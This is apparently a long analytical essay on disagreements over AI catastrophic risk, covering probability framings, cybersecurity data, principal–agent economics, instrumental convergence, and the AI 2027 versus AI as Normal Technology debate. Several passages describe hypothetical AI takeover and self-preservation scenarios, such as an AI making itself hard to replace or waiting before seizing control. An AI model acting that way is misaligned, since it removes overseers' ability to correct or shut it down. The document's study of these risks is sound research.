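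Remote towns protect the species from extinction but do little to prevent a loss of control. If AI systems ran the armies, power stations and factories, the people of Iqaluit might live on for generations without being able to change anything. A participant called Pascal also thought an AI could wait, first winning enough public favour to reshape the world until very few people lived out of its reach.

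The two groups also disagreed about human institutions. Sceptics expected governments to clamp down as AI became more threatening, as they have with self-driving cars. Riley, on the concerned side, answered that regulation usually comes years after the first problems, and that efforts to control nuclear weapons and climate change have only partly succeeded. A government response would work if the first serious harm were survivable and the response were quick enough, but neither is certain.

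### Five locks on one door, or five doors

Multiplying probabilities can make catastrophe look likely or unlikely, depending on how the argument is set up. Suppose that a catastrophe needs five steps, each with a probability of 0.5. The risk is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Now suppose that survival needs five safeguards to hold, each with a probability of 0.8. All five hold with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the risk is about 67%. The second estimate is more than twenty times the first, even though it assumes that each safeguard will probably hold.

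Teshi, a concerned participant in the 2023 study, named the two styles of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". Default-success reasoning treats catastrophe as conjunctive, meaning that several things must all happen to bring it about, while default-failure reasoning treats it as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures could cause it.

A burglar who has a 20% chance of picking any given lock will get through a door with five locks about 0.03% of the time. If the five locks are on separate doors to the house, the burglar needs to pick only one and gets in 67% of the time. Evidence about the quality of particular safeguards will therefore not settle the dispute unless people also know whether an AI would have to defeat all of them or just one.

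Both calculations assume that the steps are independent, and they rarely are. Suppose the coming decades are equally likely to be well or badly governed. If each safeguard holds with a probability of 0.98 in the good case and 0.62 in the bad one, the average is still 0.8, but the risk falls from 67% to 50%. If each of the five steps to catastrophe has a probability of 0.1 in the good case and 0.9 in the bad one, the average is still 0.5, but the risk rises from 3% to 30%. If the steps in each calculation always succeeded or failed together, the five steps to catastrophe would give a risk of 50% and the five safeguards only 20%, reversing the order of the two estimates.

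The estimate also depends on how many steps a forecaster divides the scenario into. If a catastrophe requires ten steps, each with a probability of 0.5, the risk is 0.1%. If avoiding it requires ten safeguards that each have a 0.8 chance of holding, the risk is 89%. A forecaster who splits a 0.5 step into two equally likely ones should give each about 0.71, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. Giving each 0.5 instead halves the estimated risk, though only the outline has changed. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

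Forecasters can account for correlation between steps by estimating the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for the period up to 2070 in a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
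| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

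Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% the following year. His result is sensitive to modest changes. Someone who accepted his other figures but gave the third, fourth and fifth premises 80% each would get 25%. Most of the dispute over robustness concerns the fifth premise. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that people would keep or regain control even after a trillion dollars of damage.

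Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, listed what has to go right to avoid ruin. A careful developer must have enough time and a workable plan for using AGI safely. Researchers must see every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it. The first organisation to reach AGI must recognise a false solution, notice warning signs and avoid leaking its methods. Soares put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

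He anticipated the objection that these conditions are correlated, and agreed that a society that can solve one of the problems is more likely to solve the others. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate probabilities. But he thought the common cause was general competence, and that humanity had little of it. His evidence was the US government's handling of COVID-19, including a ban on private testing. He wrote that his argument would fail if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else.

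A commenter called titotal noticed that Soares's list of premises left out how likely an early rogue AI was to defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares's, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. His example was AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human thought about Go after roughly 72 hours playing against itself. He called this a strong hint and not a proof, which seems right, since a program can play millions of games of Go without anyone trying to stop it.

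Nearly everything on the list is a condition for building AI that stays under control, so the list is a reason to expect an uncontrolled AI but cannot show that one would cause a catastrophe. The missing premise is that nobody could stop the system later, which believers in a robust world deny. Carlsmith made this a separate premise and gave it a 40% probability, while Soares's argument requires it to be close to certain.

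### Attack and defence in 2026

The balance of offence and defence is how easy it is to attack something compared with protecting it. Software security is a useful test case because AI has rapidly changed the work of both attackers and defenders, and several organisations track these changes.

Publicly reported software flaws receive a number, known as a CVE, in a shared catalogue. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new ones for 2026 by 13 November. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. The rise surprised specialists. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported a July forecast of roughly 66,000 for the year. These totals are only a rough measure of danger because organisations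 differ in what they report (Epoch AI, 2026). Linux, for example, began assigning numbers to thousands of routine bug fixes in 2024.

Attackers have so far exploited very few of the new flaws. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found that 45% more flaws were published in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but the number newly known to have been exploited rose by only 10%, to 495. That was 1.4% of the total, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023, and Cornelißen reports that the share was still about 1.4% in November. Flaws found with AI were exploited no more often than the rest, with attackers using 14 of 1,061. Someone who believes the world is robust would expect something like this, since defenders are using the same tools to find flaws first.

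Other figures are less comforting. A steady 1.4% share is 700 flaws when the total is 50,000 and 1,400 when it is 100,000. Garrity also found that the median time between the publication of a flaw and its known exploitation had fallen from 120 days to 80. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's researchers, who keep a separate count, recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The researchers also found that hackers were getting better at using AI to study patches. A patch reveals the flaw it fixes, so publishing one can help attackers target anyone who has not yet installed it.

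Most of what AI finds has also yet to reach the catalogue. In May, Anthropic said its AI had made 23,019 findings. By the middle of the year, Garrity could trace only 126 published flaws to them, or about 0.5%. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck's count of published flaws from Anthropic had risen to 442 by 9 November. These figures do not count repairs, and some of the delay is ordinary, because maintainers need time to check a report and test a repair. But the figures suggest that AI has so far sped up the search for flaws much more than the work that follows.

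The low share of flaws that are exploited is good evidence about today's criminals, who mostly want money and can ignore a flaw if an easier one will do. It is weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do with the whole backlog of flaws. The AI agents that broke into companies during tests in 2026 were not seeking profit. A count of flaws also does not measure how much harm each one can do. The WannaCry attack of 2017 relied on a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, yet it disrupted organisations in about 150 countries, including British hospitals. A young researcher then registered a web address he had found in the code, which turned out to stop the attack from spreading.

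Software is also unusually easy to repair because a company can restore its files from a backup, whereas deaths in an epidemic are permanent. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched leading specialists on a demanding test, and fell back to 0.4% if strong safeguards were also in place. Over ten years, those rates add up to about 3%, 14% and 4%. The experts evidently thought that AI could raise the risk considerably and that safeguards could prevent most of the increase. Governments and companies may not adopt those safeguards, however, and an epidemic of that size would still fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

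### What past survival can show

Predictions of doom have a poor record. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but farmers raised food production faster than the population grew. Blake, one of the sceptics in the 2023 study, compared the fear of AI to the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. Programmers had spent years correcting that fault, which weakens the comparison. James described a similar "warning paradox", saying his forecast was low partly because the people working on AI safety were so worried.

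A record of survival is also limited as evidence of safety, because people who look back will always find that their species survived, whether the danger was small or they were lucky. Suppose that a thousand planets develop a risky technology, with a 1% chance of killing everyone on half of the planets and a 50% chance on the other half. About 745 planets survive, and 250 of those faced the 50% risk. For a historian on a surviving planet, the probability of having faced the greater danger falls only from 50% to 34%. Some philosophers think that even this change is too large, because no historian could have observed anything other than survival.

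This bias hides only disasters that leave no survivors. Most people would survive a disaster that killed 15% of the world's population, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, and they would record it. No man-made disaster of the past two centuries has come close to that figure. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's people. This record is evidence that ordinary technologies seldom devastate civilization, and Bostrom's appeal to luck does not fully explain it.

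Humanity's survival so far is much weaker evidence about the risk from new technologies than about the risk from natural hazards. Humanity has lasted for about 300,000 years, which would be almost impossible if natural hazards had carried even a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years. If they had carried a 1% chance of a global war every year, the chance of avoiding one until now would still have been more than 40%. For a technology that is five years old, even a 10% yearly risk of catastrophe would leave a 59% chance that none had happened yet. There is no track record for AI that outperforms people at most mental work.

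Near misses are more informative, because survivors can study what prevented the disaster. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Someone who believes the world is robust can count Petrov as one of its barriers against catastrophe, while someone who believes it is fragile will ask whether another officer would have made the same decision.

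## Should advanced AI be understood as an economy or as an agent?

Suppose a shipping company lets an AI system set its prices, plan its routes, hire its staff and invest its profits. The system does all of this better than the managers, who soon can no longer follow its reasoning. To find out what would prevent a catastrophe, an economist would ask who else sells such systems, what the owners can observe, and what happens to a system that cheats. A decision theorist would instead ask what the system is trying to achieve, and what it would do about managers who got in its way.

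### The system as an agent

People who use the agent-theoretic lens usually model an advanced AI as a maximiser of expected utility. Such an agent gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action a with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o

P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. Suppose the shipping system's utility is the money it earns. A short route through a dangerous strait has a 90% chance of earning £1 million and a 10% chance of losing £5 million, so it earns £400,000 on average. A longer route earns £500,000 for certain, so the system chooses it.

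The case for applying this formula to language models, even though nobody writes it into them, rests on coherence theorems. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best known of these in the 1940s. They proved that an agent behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function if its preferences meet four conditions. First, the agent can compare any two options. Second, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Third, if it ranks B between A and C, it finds some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. Fourth, mixing the same chance of a third option into two gambles does not change which of them it prefers.

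An agent whose preferences run in a circle can lose money for nothing. Suppose a trading program prefers copper to tin, tin to zinc and zinc to copper, and will pay £1 to swap a metal for one it prefers. After three swaps it has the metal it started with and £3 less. Yudkowsky and others conclude that AI will look more like an expected-utility maximiser as it becomes more capable, because training, or the AI itself, will remove such waste.

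The theorems do not determine what the agent wants. A system could be perfectly coherent and want only to carry out its latest instruction and then stop. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, since one can always invent a function that gives 1 to whatever the system did and 0 to everything else. To predict that the shipping system will resist its managers, a pessimist also has to assume that it cares about long-term results in the world. The theorems' conditions are open to doubt as well. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that an agent can be unable to compare some options, and so break the first condition, without ever losing money in this way, as long as it refuses anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

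Pessimists use instrumental convergence to explain how an AI's goals could make it dangerous. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defines this as the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals are. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in 2008. A system whose goal is profit needs money, computing power and time to act, and so does one whose goal is to cut a fleet's emissions or find a new prime number. None of these systems can achieve much once it has been switched off.

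A toy calculation illustrates why most possible goals would give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose an agent can reach any of 1,000 states if it keeps running, but only one if someone switches it off. If every ranking of the 1,001 states is equally likely, being switched off comes first for about one goal in a thousand. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021. But developers do not draw goals at random. They reward some behaviour and penalise other behaviour, and a system rewarded thousands of times for stopping on request may well be one of the exceptions.

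An agent can have its own reason to accept an off switch, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017. Suppose the shipping system wants whatever the owners want, but thinks a merger is equally likely to gain them £10 million or lose them £10 million. Going ahead without asking them is worth nothing on average. If the owners know which it is and can stop a bad merger, letting them decide is worth £5 million on average. The incentive disappears if the system becomes sure it knows better than the owners, or if it never cared about their interests.

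### The system as an employee

Economists would first point out that rival firms have systems similar to the company's AI. These systems specialise in different work and compete on price. The ships, servers and bank accounts belong to people who can go to court. Bottlenecks slow even a brilliant system, as waiting for chips slows AI research. However well the AI plans a voyage, the company must still buy fuel and pay port fees.

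Principal–agent theory is the branch of economics closest to the managers' problem. A principal hires an agent who has different interests and whose work the principal cannot fully observe. An agency rent is any gain the agent makes from this beyond what it would need to take the job.

Suppose a voyage earns £100,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A careful agent succeeds 80% of the time and a lazy one 40%, but the agent would need £10,000 to make up for the effort of being careful. If the owner could watch the agent, she would pay £10,000 for care and keep £70,000 on average. But she sees only the result, so she offers a bonus for success. The bonus must be at least £25,000, because care raises the chance of earning it by 40 percentage points, and 40% of £25,000 is £10,000. With that bonus, a careful agent earns £20,000 on average, which is £10,000 more than is needed to make up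 for the effort. That extra £10,000 is the agent's rent, and the owner keeps £60,000 on average.

Being unable to observe the agent's effort therefore costs the owner some money, but she still does better than the £40,000 she would get from a lazy agent without a bonus. This reassuring result depends on the model's assumption that the agent can only work or shirk, and cannot take the £100,000 and shut the owner out.

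Some researchers think economic tools suit AI well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI's instructions to a contract that leaves something out, such as what happens if a farmer delivers rotten peas. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies principal-agent theory to scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals of its own, and treats it as a case of misaligned goals and hidden information. Both works use these tools to study the behaviour that worries pessimists, so an economist does not have to assume that AI has no goals.

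### Would a smarter agent be a worse one?

In 2019 Christiano described a catastrophe without a sudden takeover. In his scenario, AI systems become very good at hitting targets that are easy to measure, such as reported profits or few complaints to the police, while the things people actually care about are gradually lost. Some systems also learn to seek influence, and people eventually lose control of them.

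Hanson answered in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this did not fit what economists know about agents. He found it plausible that if an agent became twice as productive, rents and losses would also roughly double, leaving the principal better off. He knew of no work showing that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Economists' models typically assume perfectly rational agents, yet the rents in them are usually modest. He suspected that a rich twelve-year-old, such as a king or queen who needs help running a kingdom, would do better with more capable advisers.

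Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argued that economists find modest losses from disloyal agents because they study places where courts and rivals punish betrayal. His counterexamples were child kings. Richard III, the "protector" of Edward V of England, deposed him in 1483 and probably had him killed. *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019) added Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, a ten-year-old king whose chief administrator removed him after 36 days. A commenter objected that these examples were a biased selection, and that the useful comparison was between how often advisers deposed children and how often they deposed adults. The objection is right, and Armstrong had no such figures. His examples still show that an agent can take everything from a principal who has no one to enforce the bargain.

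Hanson's own list of what makes agents hard to manage also gives some reason for worry, because it includes hidden actions, unusual agents and agents who can easily coordinate. Thousands of copies of one AI might coordinate much better than human employees do.

*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) is the most careful review of the question. Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents, and he said it did not. AI systems might earn ordinary rents for years and later use the money and influence to displace people. Similarly, if an employee buys a gun with her wages and shoots her employer, the harm is not counted as part of her rent.

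Carlier and Davidson also looked for models in which the agent reasons better than the principal, and found two after a long search and conversations with several specialists. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out the surprise that Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear. The economists they consulted doubted that adding unforeseen actions would teach much, because the conclusion would follow directly from the actions the modeller put in. Small changes to a model can also change its results, so findings about insurance salesmen may not carry over to AI.

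It is uncertain whether AI agents would get rents at all. Carlier and Davidson first wrote that they would, then changed this to "could" after a commenter, Wei Dai, pointed to a standard model in which the agent gets none. Competition can reduce rents, and AI systems are easy to copy. In the voyage example, the owner could recover the whole £10,000 if rival agents bid for the job by offering her an upfront fee.

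They gave Hanson some support on enforcement. Courts may cope well with AI systems about as clever as people, and powerful AIs could help police others. They also thought that people would stop using AIs that broke their agreements. This last point is doubtful, as one reader noted, because people would first have to notice the breach, and a company making record profits has little reason to look for one.

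Hanson replied that critics of economics always complain about its assumptions, and that real employers often don't know what their employees might do, yet the world copes. He put the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different. Experience with human agents justifies starting from his view, but in that experience the principal, or someone on her side, could usually dismiss the agent. Pessimists doubt that this will remain true.

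For the shipping company, the economic account predicts that the AI will take a little for itself, perhaps some spare computing power, while the owners grow richer. The agent-theoretic account predicts that an AI with the wrong goals will also make the owners richer as long as they can replace it, but will meanwhile use its contracts and contacts to make itself hard to remove. Since years of good profits would fit either account, it would be much more informative to test how such a system behaves when it believes it can avoid replacement without anyone noticing.

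### Many services instead of one mind

The company might not need a single system in charge. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made this case in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He started from the fact that people develop AI by building systems for particular tasks, each with limited time and computing power. He called the result comprehensive AI services. One service forecasts demand for shipping, a second proposes routes, a third checks the proposals for errors, and people choose among them. Other services help design new ones, so AI can speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself. Together, the services could do everything a superintelligence could do.

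Drexler separated broad knowledge from broad goals. A translation service may need to know a great deal about the world, but it can use that knowledge to translate a page and then stop. This distinction has held up well, since one language model can now handle law, poetry and programming in answer to separate requests. It also bears on agency rents because, as Carlier and Davidson note, a system switched off after each job has trouble saving anything for later.

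The main objection is that customers want agents. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that systems that act for themselves would outcompete those that only advise, because waiting for a human to approve every step is slow. Agents would also learn better, since they could choose what to try next. As he expected, AI companies now sell agents that work alone on long tasks. Drexler accepted that people could build agents, but thought they could get most of the benefits without doing so. Even if he is right, a shipping firm will find it expensive to have a human approve each step once its rivals have stopped doing so.

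Limited services can also combine into a less limited system. If the company links its forecaster to a planner, a negotiator and a program that rents further services, and runs them continuously, the combined system may pursue profit as persistently as any single agent. Testing each part separately would not reveal this. Drexler's proposal therefore gives more reason to believe that a safer design is possible than that competing firms will choose it.

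### Why trade may not protect wages

Economists have another reason for optimism, which applies even if machines become better than people at everything. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* (2026) illustrates it with a master weaver who is faster than his apprentice at every task. The apprentice still winds the bobbins, because the master would have to stop weaving to do it himself.

The same holds for the shipping company. Suppose that in an hour its AI can write 100 route plans or 50 customer letters, while a clerk can write one plan or two letters. The AI gives up two plans for each letter it writes, while a clerk gives up half a plan. If the AI moves one hour from letters to plans, the company gains 100 plans and loses 50 letters. Clerks can replace those letters by moving 25 hours from plans to letters, writing 25 fewer plans. The company ends up with the same number of letters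 and 75 more plans.

Comparative advantage shows that the clerk has something to sell, but it doesn't set the price. If the AI writes 50 letters an hour and an hour of its computing costs £500, each letter costs the company £10, so a clerk who writes two an hour can earn up to £20. If the AI's hour costs £5, the clerk's comparative advantage is unchanged, but the clerk can earn at most 20p an hour.

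*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) turned this idea into a model of a whole economy. In the model, AI can do every kind of work and the supply of computing power grows without limit, so wages settle at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. Comparative advantage does not reserve essential work for people. If only humans repaired power lines, the number of lines would stay roughly fixed while everything else grew, and using AI for repairs would soon become worthwhile. People might keep some work that growth does not depend on, such as crafts or hospitality.

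In Restrepo's model, wages stay positive and are on average higher than before AI, because output becomes far cheaper to produce. But labour's share of income falls towards zero. He cites estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁸ operations a second and that computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Ten billion brains would then supply one part in 10²⁶ of all computation.

His basic model contains workers and computing power but no fixed supply of land. Suppose an acre can feed one person or hold solar panels that earn £200,000 a year for an AI company. Farmers will have to pay a similar rent, and food prices will rise to cover it. A clerk whose wage has not changed may no longer be able to afford food. Something like this happened to horses. They could still pull carts when lorries arrived, but their work no longer paid for their feed and stabling, and the number of horses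 and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960.

Econlib accepts that trade does not guarantee anyone a particular share of the gains, but expects scarce computing power to protect wages. It points out that the spacing between today's transistor gates is only about 140 times the width of a carbon atom. But shrinking transistors by that factor in both dimensions would fit nearly 20,000 times as many on a chip. Better software can lower the cost further.

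People who own land or shares could live well in Restrepo's economy without working, and governments could tax the owners to support everyone else. Both arrangements rely on AI systems, or the people who control them, continuing to respect human property and law, as the theory of trade assumes they will.

### Byrnes against the economists

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, blames such assumptions on economists' education. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025), he argued that the words "labour" and "capital" mislead them. Because AGI is not human, he wrote, economists class it as capital, like injection-moulding machines, even though it could found companies and learn new trades as workers do. He also criticised them for judging change by GDP, which Yudkowsky, in his argument with Christiano, had called a poor gauge of AI progress.

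His most technical argument is that AGI would combine two economic patterns. When the human population grows, wages need not fall in the long run, because there is always more useful work to do. When a factory makes more of a product, its costs tend to fall with experience. More AGIs would therefore make AGIs cheaper to produce without running out of profitable work, so their number would keep growing and the market would never reach equilibrium. Finally, he charges that economists compare trade with isolation and forget a third option, "killing people and taking their stuff".

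Two economists who replied agreed with Byrnes. One, a professor who shares his fears, said that colleagues tend to assume AI will always be a tool under human control. Other commenters defended the profession. One answered that a market can balance supply and demand at every moment while it grows, and that shortages of chips and electricity could slow the growth Byrnes expects. The same commenter thought economists ignore AI coups because they doubt AI will have the ability or the inclination to stage one, and noted that Tyler Cowen, an economist Byrnes had criticised, describes AI as partly labour and partly capital. Byrnes replied that he was complaining about people who had never considered AGI possible, not those who think it is far away.

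The point about violence is the strongest of the four, because no theory of voluntary exchange can show that the exchange will stay voluntary. The point about prices is weaker, because economics can analyze a market that grows quickly, and Restrepo models one.

### What two surveys found

Field's survey gives some evidence that experts divide along these lines. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 responded. Their answers formed two clusters, which Field named "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People in the first cluster tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those in the second expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

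Only 21% of the respondents knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Of these, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But the correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through the fellowship that funded the study, and their answers may explain part of this small correlation. People interested in the subject may also have been more willing to respond.

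Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) compared professions more directly in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy organisations, and 38 superforecasters. They asked for forecasts of the American economy, both unconditional and on the assumption that AI would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives the median forecasts.

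| Group | Yearly growth in 2045–49, all things considered | Yearly growth in 2045–49 if AI progress is rapid | Share of adults working or seeking work in 2050 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |

The AI specialists expected faster growth than the economists. An economy growing at 5.3% doubles in about 13 years, and one growing at 3.5% takes 20. But Karger and colleagues found that forecasts differed more within each profession than between the two. The economists' pooled forecast for rapid progress gave a 10% chance of growth above 8.4%. The study also found that the economists disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

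About 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, and the researchers adjusted their results for this. A more important limit here is that the survey covered growth, jobs and wealth, but not whether people would stay in control. Two forecasters could therefore give the same figure for growth and still disagree completely about the shipping company's AI.

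Neither survey can show whether training shapes people's views or people choose fields that suit the views they already hold, because respondents had already chosen their fields. Someone who fears AI might become a safety researcher for that reason, and then learn the term "instrumental convergence" at work. Field also ran a small experiment in which he gave each respondent one of four short texts, three of them warnings about AI or other technology and one an ordinary news article. Respondents' opinions barely changed. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments, since five minutes of reading is far less exposure than a degree.

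Byrnes conceded that computer scientists and neuroscientists often make the same mistakes as economists, which weakens the case against economics courses in particular. Hanson, an economist, expects machines to transform the economy, and Restrepo, also an economist, takes AGI as his starting point. Because people within each profession disagree so much, training can explain only part of the dispute. Questioning the same students before and after they study economics or AI safety would help show how large that part is.

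## Why do AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology expect such different futures?

In April 2025 two groups of writers published long accounts of AI's future that start from opposite assumptions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and three others. It describes month by month how AI could overtake people in 2027. In one ending AI kills nearly everyone a few years later, and in the other its developers slow down in time. Twelve days later the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades.

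Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their goal was "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition". They mean "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription to treat it as a tool that people can and should control.

### From a new method to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from an AI method to its effects on society into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products with it. People learn to use the products. Finally, organisations, professions and laws adapt. Most of AI's benefits and harms come in the later stages, and each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen.

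They cite ChatGPT as an example of the gap between a method and a product. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, hardly anyone was using them in ChatGPT. Use rose sharply only when GPT-5 began switching to a reasoning model automatically.

The last stage is usually the slowest. When factory owners first bought electric motors in the late nineteenth century, many replaced the steam engine but kept the shafts and belts that carried its power around the building. The big gains in productivity came around the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

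AI use can also be widespread but light. Narayanan cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The study estimated a labour productivity gain of 0.125% to 0.875%, a quarter of the share of hours, which assumes that an hour of work with AI produces about 25% more. Even if AI doubled the output of those hours, the gain would be at most 3.5% until people used it for more of their work.

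### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. Humans have become more powerful through better tools and institutions rather than better brains. If AI is another tool, better AI makes people more powerful too. A fair comparison would therefore set AI against trained people with computers, not people working unaided.

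On this basis, *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. More computation keeps finding better moves in chess, but chance soon limits how accurate a forecast can be. If a candidate really has a 60% chance of winning, no forecaster can do better than say 60%.

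Alexander objected that human evolution never selected for accurate election forecasting, so people are unlikely to be near the limit of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor thought he had missed the point, because they attribute human ability to training and tools rather than biology. But a trained team with good tools may also be far from the limit. Only a contest between such a team and an AI could show how much room for improvement is left.

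The argument about power also assumes that AI remains a tool. An AI that controlled its own money and computers would have power that its owners did not share.

### A shortcut through the laboratory

*AI 2027* expects the important changes to happen first inside an AI company. The fictional firm OpenBrain builds an AI that programs better than its best engineers, and runs 200,000 copies of it in March 2027. Bottlenecks such as computing power limit the speedup in its research on algorithms to about four times. This faster research produces an AI that is also better than the best people at choosing and interpreting experiments, and by the end of the year that AI has helped build a superintelligence. This sequence depends on a high enough return on research, which nobody has measured well. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the scenario as a fast case,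 at about the 80th percentile, rather than as the team's median forecast.

From then on, the superintelligence can work on removing the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, by helping to design robots and refit factories and by influencing officials to cut red tape. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, names AI companies, governments and armed forces as the three adopters that matter most to its case. AI companies are lightly regulated and already use their own newest models, so slow adoption in hospitals would do little to delay them.

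### Careful users and eager ones

For evidence of slow adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

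The AI Futures Project answered that these were the most conservative users, and that the most aggressive ones would set the pace. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These people did not wait for their institutions to buy a system and train them to use it.

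The two kinds of evidence concern different stages. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan may catch a mistake, but the number of patients the hospital treats still depends on its beds, nurses and insurers. Surveys of individual users are therefore compatible with the claim that organisations adapt slowly, though they refute any suggestion that people will avoid using AI until somebody has shown it to be safe.

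The two sides disagree in a similar way about self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-driving took over two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous, whereas a program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself. The AI Futures Project replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argued that self-driving took so long because AI learns inefficiently from data, and that there is no reason to assume this will last.

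More efficient learning would shorten training, but not necessarily testing. A company needs about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars kill fewer than one person per 100 million miles, however quickly the cars learned to drive. Regulators could accept simulations instead, or customers could decide not to wait for proof. An army at war might well go ahead without proof, which is one reason the AI Futures Project pays so much attention to armies.

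### Can the two views be combined?

The AI Futures Project called its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". It expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and thought that arguments about what AI cannot do would become irrelevant once the resulting systems existed.

Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed that loop. In September 2025 they explained why in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in a guide to the essay of the same name. They argued that most limits on an AI's power are outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Their expectation of a slow transformation therefore did not depend on AI progress stalling. Readers who had moved towards their view after GPT-5 disappointed them had misunderstood it, and a breakthrough would be no reason to doubt it.

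Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents agree that the obstacles are outside the system, but expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to overcome them. Much therefore depends on whether an AI that improves mainly inside a laboratory would become good at things it could not practise there, such as winning over a ministry or running a mine. If it still needed years of trial and error in the world, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about the pace of change even if research became very fast.

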